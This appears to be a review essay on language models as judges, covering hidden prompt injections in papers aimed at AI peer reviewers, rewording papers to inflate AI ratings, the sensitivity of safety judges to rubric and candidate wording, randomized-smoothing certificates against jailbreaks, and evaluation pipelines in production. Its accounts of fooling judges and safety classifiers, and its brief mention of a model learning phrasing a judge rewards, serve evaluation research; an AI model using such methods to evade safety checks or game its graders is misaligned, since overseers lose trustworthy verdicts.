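When a language model reviews a manuscript for a journal or conference, the manuscript is the candidate, the reviewer guidelines are the rubric and the rating is the verdict. Authors have a strong motive to influence the rating because their careers depend on publication, and they can test drafts on the same commercial models that reviewers use.

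AI reviewing is already common. In the largest deployment so far, the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The organisers of CHI 2027, a conference on human-computer interaction, are piloting AI-assisted tools but keeping people responsible for the reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, 2026).

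*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey at the ICML 2026 conference in which 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using language models said they had used one anyway. ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to the ban or to a policy that allowed limited help, and which policy they got had almost no effect on ratings or decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because many reviewers broke the rules under both policies and the experiment didn't test what happens when authors try to manipulate the model.

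### Hidden instructions

According to The Japan Times, the newspaper Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained hidden instructions, in white text or tiny fonts, asking AI reviewers for praise. According to The Decoder, a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. The CVPR and ICLR conferences now treat hidden instructions as collusion, and ICML can reject all of an author's submissions over one offence. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper whose authors had confirmed inserting such an instruction. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this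 paper a good review’* (2026), Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a hidden instruction in a preprint by searching the file for a single word, but the journal version didn't contain it.

### Rewriting only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstracts of 100 papers. Forty were rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, 40 were AI-written papers that an experimental conference had rejected, and 20 had appeared in *Nature Communications*. The reviewing models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, rated each paper eight times before the rewrite and eight times after, on a ten-point scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above.

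The team tried three kinds of rewriting and counted a rewrite as successful if it raised the average rating significantly (at the 5% level). Taking the best of the three, the manipulation rate on the 80 rejected papers was about 38%. Successful rewrites raised the average rating by 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

Three tests at the 5% level would succeed by chance for at most about 15% of papers, so the effect is real. The paper also reports that over 60% of papers got some increase, but this figure means little because the best rewrite would beat the original in up to 75% of cases even if rewriting did nothing. Each of the four versions would then be equally likely to have the highest average.

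The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 exclude the papers where manipulation failed. If those papers' ratings stayed the same, the average gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. On the *Nature Communications* papers, the manipulation rate was 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT. The GPT rate is one paper out of 20, which is what chance alone would produce.

The best evidence that the models made a mistake is that their ratings for soundness rose more than their ratings for presentation, even though the rewrites did not change the methods and evidence that soundness covers. But human reviewers did not rate both versions, so the study's assumption that the rewrites left each paper's merit unchanged is untested. One of the three kinds of rewriting was meant to exaggerate the paper's contribution, and a careful human reviewer might have marked the paper down for that.

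Hiding which model is used offers only partial protection. Abstracts rewritten to raise one model's ratings also raised ratings from others, though less often. Each rewrite cost the team about $1 and took five minutes.

### Revising the whole paper

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised the presentation of whole papers while keeping the methods, experiments and results fixed in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*. Across three reviewing models, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, and the average gain over all papers was 1.21. One paper's rating rose from 3 to 6. The AI reviewer criticised the original version for using only two datasets, then listed the same two datasets as a strength of the revised version.

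For comparison, an AI agent also revised papers repeatedly without trying to game the reviewer. This raised ratings by 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while deliberate gaming on the same papers raised them by 1.53 and 1.02. An author who only wanted to improve the paper could therefore get more than half of the gain that gaming produced.

A single rewrite produced much smaller gains, of 0.33 and 0.25. On these figures, a large gain takes more work than *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) implies. That position paper, which opposes AI-written reviews, calls their scores "trivially gameable" through this kind of rewriting. Evidence also still limited the ratings, as papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, however well the authors presented them.

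### Why no filter can separate the two

A conference can find hidden text by comparing the words in a file with those visible on the page, and remove it without harming an honest paper. Better wording is different because authors are supposed to write clearly, and ICLR's rubric includes a score for presentation.

A filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish an abstract written to help readers from an identical one picked from 20 drafts because an AI reviewer rated it highest. Perplexity filters, which already rejected many honest submissions in RobustJudge, have even less signal to detect here, since two of the three kinds of rewriting caused no obvious change in how predictable the abstracts were.

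### Scoring several wordings of the same paper

A conference could instead test how much a rating depends on the wording. It would have a model produce several neutral rewordings of each paper, ask the AI reviewer to rate every version several times, and examine the spread. Some of the spread is noise, because ratings of the same text vary, so the organisers would subtract it:

variance due to wording = variance of the versions' averages − (variance between repeat ratings) / r

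where r is the number of ratings per version. Suppose the submitted paper averages 6.0 over eight ratings and five rewordings average 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6. The variance of the six averages is 0.56. If repeat ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, noise accounts for 0.64/8 = 0.08 of it. The remaining 0.48 is a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. An author who could pick the best of 20 such wordings would gain about 1.3 points over a typical one.

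The conference could then use the rewordings' average, 4.8, instead of the submitted version's 6.0. A strong result would still count because every version contains it, but a benefit that depends on one phrasing would mostly disappear. Punishing authors whose own version scores highest would be a mistake, because with five rewordings, one honest paper in six would score highest by luck, or about 4,000 of the 24,000 papers at a conference the size of ICML.

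In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 120 ICLR submissions. Two models rewrote each paper in opposite directions on six aspects of style, and five AI reviewers rated the results. Stressing a paper's results raised ratings by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered ratings by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised ratings by 0.19, while more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. Changes in vocabulary and sentence structure barely changed ratings. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered ratings by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

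Low ratings tended to rise after rewriting, and high ratings tended to fall. Random variation in ratings would produce the same pattern, because an unusually low first rating is likely to be followed by a higher one. This may partly explain why Li, Zhang and colleagues found that low initial ratings were the easiest to inflate.

Li, Wang and colleagues paid $29,166 for their rewrites and about 42,400 reviews, or 69 cents per review. At that price, rating six versions of a paper eight times each would cost about $33, and testing 24,000 papers would cost about $800,000. Rewording only the abstracts and using small models would be far cheaper. Li, Zhang and colleagues got roughly 120 reviews for $1, which implies about $10,000 for all 24,000 papers. But the test has to use the model that reviews the submissions, so a conference that uses an expensive model can't get the lower price.

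People would also have to check that the rewordings preserve the content. Checking five reworded abstracts for each of 120 papers would take 100 hours at ten minutes per abstract.

Even then, the test would miss a good deal:

- An invented result appears in every version, so the rating stays high and the spread stays small.
- A faithful rewording may carry over the exaggeration that misled the reviewer.
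- If the AI reviewer likes the rewriting model's style, every reworded version gets the same undeserved boost.
- A reviewer that gives every paper a 5 has no spread at all and is useless.

The spread also doesn't measure how much of the effect is legitimate. Measuring that would require people to rate both the original and reworded versions. The AI reviewer's error would then be the change in its ratings minus the change in the human ratings. But human ratings are noisy. If individual ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study would need separate reviews of both versions of about 140 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change.

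### What AI reviewers do well

An AI reviewer whose ratings are unreliable can still write a useful review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

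| Reviewer | Correct | Good on all three counts |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. They were especially good at checking statistics and reading the submitted code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. About 26% of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. Their most common faults were not knowing a field's norms, demanding too much, and complaining that something was missing when the paper contained it.

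The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. People could make as many as they liked, including minor ones that lower the percentage. A short list makes a high percentage easier to reach, although Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for AI. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that were good on all three counts, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2.

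The AI reviewers also resembled one another more than people did. Of all possible pairings of points from two AI reviewers, about 21% made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two people. Kim and colleagues measured this with an LLM judge and corrected for its errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using a single calibration for all types of pair. This could overstate the overlap between AI reviewers, because their reviews share a format that could make unrelated points look alike. But the judge's specificity would have to fall from 97% to about 82% on AI pairs to explain the whole difference, so most of the overlap is probably real. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore add less independent scrutiny than a panel of people.

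Newer models appear to have closed the gap in correctness. King and Worthington compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, and found the AI reviews were better on every measure and had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. GPT-5.5 judged most of the comparisons, but former journal editors who assessed a sample also preferred the AI reviews.

These results don't contradict the rewriting studies, because neither comparison tested papers tailored to an AI reviewer. They suggest using the criticisms and ignoring the rating. An editor can check whether the code contains a bug, but has no comparable way to check a 6 out of 10. But checking the criticisms in a review won't reveal those that clever presentation has suppressed. For the paper whose rating rose from 3 to 6, three of the six original criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder,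 although the experiments were the same.

### What carries over to security evaluation

Legitimate rewording becomes a problem whenever someone can try several versions of a text on a judge. A software company could keep rewording its account of a vulnerability, without adding false statements or hidden instructions, until an automated triage system rates the vulnerability as minor. Hiding which model is the judge would help only partly, as it did with AI reviewers.

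Rewording tests should work better in security than in peer review, because presentation is part of a paper's merit but usually doesn't affect whether a text is dangerous. When Eiras and colleagues changed the style of chatbot outputs, the human labels stayed almost the same, so nearly every change in a judge's verdict was an error. Peer review has no such stable human judgments to compare against. In two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, which Kim and colleagues cite, one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted.

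Conferences can also punish authors, who sign their papers and want to publish again. The threat of punishment deters hidden instructions, but it would do little against an anonymous attacker and nothing against a model that has learned in training which phrasing a judge rewards.

Averaging ratings over rewordings suits peer review, where the aim is a fair rating for a typical presentation. In security evaluation, an attacker needs only one wording that works. If a safety judge catches 90% of harmful texts and its errors on different wordings are independent, an attacker with five wordings has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it. Security evaluators should therefore report how often a judge catches every wording of a harmful text, as well as its average accuracy.

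## Stress tests and mathematical guarantees for a judge's own verdicts

Testing a judge on five wordings of a text doesn't show how it would treat a sixth. An evaluator needs a guarantee to cover untested wordings, and researchers call two very different kinds of guarantee "certified."

A statistical bound gives an upper limit on how often a verdict changes when variations are drawn at random from a stated source. If a judge gives the same verdict on 300 randomly drawn rewordings, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rewordings from that source would change it. A worst-case certificate proves that no change within a defined set can alter the verdict. The difference matters when an attacker chooses the variation, because the attacker needs only one wording that changes the verdict, however rare.

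Both guarantees concern only the stability of the judge's verdicts. They don't cover the failure rate of the model being judged or show that the judge's original verdict was correct.

### Rewording the rubric

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often verdicts change when only the rubric's wording does. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, which serves as the rubric, and label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The test has three principles:

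1. Rewriting the rubric without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
2. Making the rubric more lenient should change verdicts, and almost always from unsafe to safe.
3. Verdicts that waver should mostly concern cases on which people also disagree.

A judge that ignored the rubric would satisfy the first principle perfectly, but the second would expose it.

The equivalent rewrites changed the grammar, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. The paper calls them "certified equivalent", which means only that three annotators agreed that each rewrite preserved six features of the rules, such as their scope and exceptions. Some rewrites still look doubtful. In the paper's example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A judge that treats a home address as private but not confidential could reasonably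 change its verdict.

Judges also change their verdicts when nothing has changed. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each judge three times on the original rubric, at temperature zero, and measured how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − disagreement between identical runs

The cases came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two collections of agent records with human safety labels. The first four judges in the table are small, cheap models.

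| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved (95% interval) | Flips from strict to lenient rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% (−0.3 to 5.7) | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% (2.9 to 10.4) | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% (3.2 to 14.6) | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% (2.4 to 10.7) | 35.0% |
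| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% (no interval given) | 59.0% |

Gemini's 7.6% flip rate excludes 153 of 735 verdicts on rewritten rubrics because the parser could not read them. Counting each as a flip would raise the rate to 26.6%.

The judges do respond to the rubric's meaning. Switching from a strict to a lenient version flipped 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues say that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but their figures contradict this, since the lenient rubric changed 32% to 71% of verdicts and the equivalent rewrites changed far fewer. The effect of equivalent rewrites still matters, because if moving an exception changes several per cent of verdicts, it could decide whether a model passes a release test.

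### A baseline that may subtract too much

GPT-5.4-mini's overall excess flip rate of 1.1% combines a rate of 3.2% on ASSEBench (95% interval 1.2 to 5.2) with a rate of −2.9% on R-Judge (−5.0 to −0.7). The negative rate means that rewriting the rubric changed fewer verdicts than rerunning the same rubric did. Weng and colleagues attribute it to noisier verdicts on R-Judge, but if the rewrites had no effect, subtracting the noise correctly should leave a rate near zero.

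The choice of reference verdict may explain this. The reference is the majority of the three original runs, and a new run disagrees with that majority less often than two single runs disagree with each other. For example, if a judge calls a case unsafe 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a new run will disagree with a three-run majority only about 12% of the time. A rewrite with no effect would then have an excess flip rate of about −6 points.

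If the flip counts do use this majority, the right amount to subtract is between half the disagreement rate and all of it. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate would then be between 1.1% and 4.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's between −0.8% and 2.4%. The paper's finding that Sol shows no excess flips is therefore uncertain. The rates for Claude and Gemini would barely change, because their identical runs seldom disagreed. Comparing a fourth run on the original rubric with the same majority would give the correct baseline.

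### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a Judge Card with these results. It records the judge's version and the test date, the rubric and cases, the output format and parsing rule, the disagreement between identical runs, the flip rates with intervals, and the number of unreadable verdicts. It also gives an overall score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

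Δ is the excess flip rate, with negative values counted as zero, and R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of flips that the paper calls unreasonable, meaning that an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear case. A case is clear if its human label is the same under strict and lenient labelling.

GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.70, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.54, Claude at 0.47 and DeepSeek at 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the unreadable verdicts are counted.

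The separate entries on the card are more useful than this score. U is a share of the flips, however rare they are, so a judge that changed only one verdict in 1,000 would score 0 if that verdict was on a clear case. Sol lost almost all its points because 31% of its flips were unreasonable, although ordinary run-to-run variation might have caused most of them.

U also depends on the sample. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous ASSEBench cases, while Claude and DeepSeek each judged twice as many clear cases as ambiguous ones. If flips were spread evenly over all cases and rewrites, U would be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for the other two. The measured values were 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude and 43% for DeepSeek, so part of GPT-5.4-mini's lead probably comes from its sample.

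A card also applies to only one rubric and one version of the judge. Under a second safety rubric, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four small judges to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude's fell to 0.5%. When the team later repeated the original test, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, perhaps because the provider had updated the model.

### Changing the candidate

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from RAND that keeps the rubric fixed and changes the candidate. It alters the candidate's layout, paraphrases its text, and changes its length. It also resubmits the original unchanged, and it can rewrite a candidate so that the verdict should change.

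They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on ten samples from each of three benchmarks: HarmBench, FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security or public safety) and PERSUADE (school essays scored from 1 to 6). These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected one:

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
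| Three layout changes | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% | 42.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are robust on HarmBench and FORTRESS but more fragile on essays, probably because the essays have six possible scores instead of two. Random guessing would match about 17% of essay scores and 50% of yes-or-no labels, so the raw percentages exaggerate the gap.

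The essay result was also poor on the unaltered text, and most alterations didn't make it worse. This suggests that judges often disagree with the expected essay score, not that presentation sways them more on essays. Layout changes lowered the match rate most on HarmBench, from 68% to as little as 50%. But with only ten samples, a single judge's score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%, so even that drop may be due to chance.

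A separate test used altered transcripts of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, missed 5 of 16 violations that the tool inserted, while Gemini flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that should have passed. The best panel of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the best single judge.

In both studies, nobody selected the variations for the damage they did. Gao shows how much selection matters. Four kinds of harmless text, added around harmful outputs, each reversed between 18% and 41% of Phi-3.5-mini's correct detections. For 57% of the detections, at least one of the four worked, so an attacker who can try all four gets this higher rate. The corresponding rates were 83% and 100% for the two Qwen judges, and 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. A judge's average flip rate can therefore look acceptable even when an attacker could easily overturn most of its correct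 verdicts.

### Voting on random fragments

The main method for getting worst-case guarantees on large models is randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. It doesn't require access to the model's weights. One version for text works like this:

1. Keep a random subset of the candidate's tokens and hide the rest.
2. Ask the judge for a verdict on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
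4. Return the majority verdict.

An attacker who changes a few tokens can influence only the samples that contain at least one of them. The other samples are identical to samples of the original text, so the judge treats them the same way. If the text has N tokens, the attacker changes r of them and each sample keeps k, the share of clean samples is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Let p be the share of samples that support the majority verdict on the original text. The attacker can change at most 1 − ρ of the votes, so with two possible verdicts the majority is safe if

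p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2

Suppose each sample keeps 20 of a candidate's 200 tokens:

| Hostile tokens | Clean samples | Agreement needed on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | more than 60% |
| 5 | 59% | more than 91.3% |
| 6 | 53% | more than 97.3% |
| 7 | 47% | no level is enough |
| 20 | 11% | no level is enough |

With seven hostile tokens, the attacker could control most of the votes, so the certificate covers at most six. Keeping fewer tokens per sample would raise that limit. With five, 59% of samples would contain none of the attacker's tokens even if the attacker changed twenty, but the judge would have to assess a 200-token text from only five tokens.

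The method is also expensive, because the evaluator has to estimate p by running the judge many times for each verdict.

### What published certificates assume

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to certifying a judge. It certifies detectors that decide whether a request is harmful, by randomly replacing tokens instead of hiding them. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for substitutions within a set region added to the request. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so the detectors may withstand more changes.

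Many certificates cover only substitutions, but an attacker can also add or remove words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, cover all three by deleting tokens at random, at a rate that depends on the text's length. They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would be only about five extra edits, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

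*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps 70% of a request's tokens in each sample and reports certificates covering about 14 or 15 changed tokens on average. This can't be right, because a single hostile token would appear in 70% of the samples and could decide the majority by itself. The theorem requires the winning verdict's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the paper's proof gives a much stricter threshold of 2(1 − ρ).

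Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, report smaller certificates, averaging 1.2 to 3.5 substituted words, with 1,000 samples per text. Their condition is

p_c − p_j > 2γ(1 − ρ)

where p_c and p_j are the shares of samples that support the winning answer and its closest rival. The factor γ is the highest chance that the answer changes when a sample contains an altered word. A smaller γ makes a certificate easier to obtain. They approximate it from the original text, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a sample contains an altered word. An attacker would choose words for which this is false. The method also replaces hidden words with similar ones, so a hostile word can still influence a sample through its replacement, which the proof doesn't allow for.

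A certificate can also depend on how attacks usually behave. SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, randomly changes characters in several copies of a request and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a set number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success rates declined gradually and did not reach zero. Their replacement guarantee allows a small chance that the attack succeeds, which they estimate from two known attack methods on two 7-billion-parameter models. This guarantee is more realistic, but it is a statistical forecast for attacks like those two, from an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

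Other certificates depend on a judge's verdicts. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies whether a model's response stays harmless, using an "oracle" that can be another language model to classify the responses. If that model can be fooled, the certificate can be wrong.

### Texts with no clean original

Even a valid smoothing certificate is poorly suited to judging, because it assumes that an attacker changed only a few tokens of an honest text. An attacker may instead have written all 200 tokens of a candidate to mislead the judge. In that case, every sample contains the attacker's text, and there is no original verdict to preserve.

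The evaluator could still certify the submitted text, which would prove that versions differing by a few tokens get the same verdict. But if the argument as a whole led the judge to a wrong verdict, nearby versions will probably do the same, and the certificate would confirm that the wrong verdict is stable. A candidate that spreads its deception evenly might even be easier to certify than one that depends on a single phrase.

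The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A paraphrase can replace most of the words and should still get the same verdict, while adding "not" to a safety instruction can reverse the correct verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that twenty added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. In that case, the detector should change its verdict.

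Wang and colleagues' certificates for mathematical word problems, which cover an average of 1.16 substituted words, show the conflict. Taken literally, a certificate for one word guarantees that the answer stays the same when any one word in the problem changes, including a number. A model that solved the problems correctly would often violate that guarantee.

Smoothing has a related problem when one token decides the verdict, such as the final answer to a calculation. If each sample keeps 20 of 200 tokens, 90% of the samples omit the answer, so the majority verdict would come from samples that don't contain what the judge was supposed to check.

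The method makes more sense when an attacker can insert only a few words into someone else's text, for example by commenting on a web page that an AI agent reads. A rubric, like the web page, has a clean original, but an operator who suspects tampering can restore the approved version instead of using the method.

### A certificate designed for judges

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a guarantee specifically for judges. The evaluator measures how far a set of scores moves under sampled changes, such as different formatting. The method then pulls all the scores towards a common centre and adds random noise. The guarantee is

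Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

D is the set of answers, D′ is the same set after a random change to one answer, and M gives the adjusted scores. The double bars denote the total distance between the two sets of scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that the scores move by more than 0.5 in total.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on 500 difficult user questions. All four met this guarantee, and their adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. They say the guarantee covers the average case, not the worst case. It applies only to the answers tested, and only to the chosen source of changes or to others whose effects are no larger.

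A more basic weakness is that the guarantee limits how far scores move but doesn't prevent a decision from changing. Suppose answer A scores 7 and answer B scores 6, but better formatting raises B to 8. If every score's distance from 5 is divided by ten, A scores 5.2, and B scores 5.1 before the formatting change and 5.3 after it. The formatting now raises B's score by only 0.2, but B still overtakes A.

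The noise doesn't solve this, because the theorem sets only a maximum amount of noise, so the guarantee would hold with almost none. A judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the guarantee.

Weng and colleagues mention another guarantee designed for judges, this one about their agreement with people. It comes from *Trust or Escalate*, a framework that lets a judge abstain when its confidence is low. They point out that abstaining would prevent rewording from flipping verdicts only if the judge's confidence reflected its sensitivity to wording.

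### What a useful guarantee would specify

A guarantee that an evaluator could rely on for a release decision would have to state:

- the exact judge, including the model version, prompt, rubric and parser
- what the attacker can change, what they know about the judge and how many attempts they get
- which changes it covers, and how to determine the right verdict after each one
- whether it limits missed harm, false alarms or both
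- whether it covers every allowed change or only a random sample, and with what confidence

When there are only a few possible changes to a judge's input, an evaluator can get a worst-case guarantee by testing them all. For example, two candidates and a rubric with five criteria can appear in 2 × 120 = 240 different orders. If the judge always gives the same verdict on identical input, running all 240 proves whether order can change the result for those candidates. This fails for a judge whose identical runs disagree 6% of the time, because its verdict on any order could change on the next run.

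For free-form text, a statistical bound on how often skilled attackers succeed is more realistic. Suppose testers who know how the judge works get 1,000 attempts to disguise each of 150 randomly chosen harmful texts, and people confirm the disguised versions are still harmful. If the judge catches every version, the evaluator can be 95% confident that such attackers would succeed on fewer than 2% of similar texts. The bound wouldn't cover attackers with better methods or more attempts, and the evaluator would have to repeat the test whenever the judge changed.

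## Evaluation pipelines in production: what the judge sees and what it misses

A judge with stable, accurate verdicts is still useless if it never receives the evidence it needs or if nothing acts on its verdicts. Three 2026 studies of working pipelines found both problems, as well as many false alarms. Here, "positive" means a defective output.

### A release gate that ignored its judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each. An LLM judge scored every conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate then passed or failed each conversation.

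In a batch of 100 conversations (numbers 166 to 265), the gate failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. In another batch (166 to 196), the pipeline caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. The study's estimate of recall (sensitivity), pooled across its batches, is about 0.18. The two catches can't have come from the gate, because the second batch lies within the first, where the gate failed nothing. The catches probably came from a separate log of low scores.

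In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, but the gate failed none because it never read the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. Of the judge's notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with order confirmation. The rubric had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

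The study is therefore poor evidence that LLM judges miss four defects in five, and Zhang and colleagues agree that the pipeline's wiring caused most of the misses. But they haven't shown their further claim that the judge already makes the right observation on most defective conversations. They sorted the judge's notes by keyword and did not match them to confirmed defects. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, at least one found a genuine defect in 15, or 19%. At that rate, about 41 of the 220 conversations would be defective, so at most a third of the judge's 125 notes could be right. Connecting the judge directly to the gate would then have blocked many sound conversations.

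Some defects are also hard to see from a single reply. In one test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after ordering and asks the agent to confirm anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine unless the judge compares it with the cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, adding the missing rubric categories and letting low scores fail the gate. They have not tested these changes.

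### Why a zero count can't be corrected

If the gate flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the defect rate, with sensitivity q1 and specificity q0, is

θ = (0 + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

The formula scales up the number of flags, and here there are none. With perfect specificity, its estimate is therefore zero for any sensitivity above zero. With a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.20, the estimate is −5%, which is impossible.

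A zero count can still give an upper bound if the sensitivity is known. If the gate caught 20% of defective conversations and never raised a false alarm, no flags in 100 conversations would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about 15% were defective. But the gate missed all 23 confirmed defects, and if it had a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing them all would be only 0.6%. Its sensitivity to these defects was probably close to zero. A gate that can't flag a defect reports zero however common the defect is, so only human review could reveal the true rate.

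### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second judge disagreed with 94% of those flags. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real decline in accuracy.

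The company improved 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, in three ways:

- Most judges now assess each output up to five times and flag it only if every run fails it.
- Each judge uses whichever model worked best for its task.
- Softer rubrics reserve a failing verdict for clear, serious problems.

On the same 2,482 test replies, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that people confirmed rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. Either the old judges missed at least 19 of the 43 confirmed failures, or the first audit, which dismissed some flags by fixed rules, was wrong about some of them. Even if the old flags had included all 43, their precision would have been only 1.1%, so the improvement is large either way.

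Unanimous panels explain only part of the drop in flags. With the rubric unchanged, using three runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40% on three of the judges, while the full set of changes reduced them by 98% across all 21. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics caused most of the reduction. Two single-run judges, which check for malformed and truncated replies, produced 30 of the 43 confirmed flags. The judges that use panels produced 57 flags, of which at most 13 were correct, a precision of no more than 23%.

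### What unanimity costs

Failing an output only when every run fails it also makes misses more likely, because a single passing run is enough to let it through. If a judge flags a failure 99% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all flag it 95% of the time. If it flags a subtler failure 70% of the time, all five will flag it only 17% of the time. Repeated runs of one model usually agree more often than independent runs would, which reduces both the extra misses and the number of false alarms prevented.

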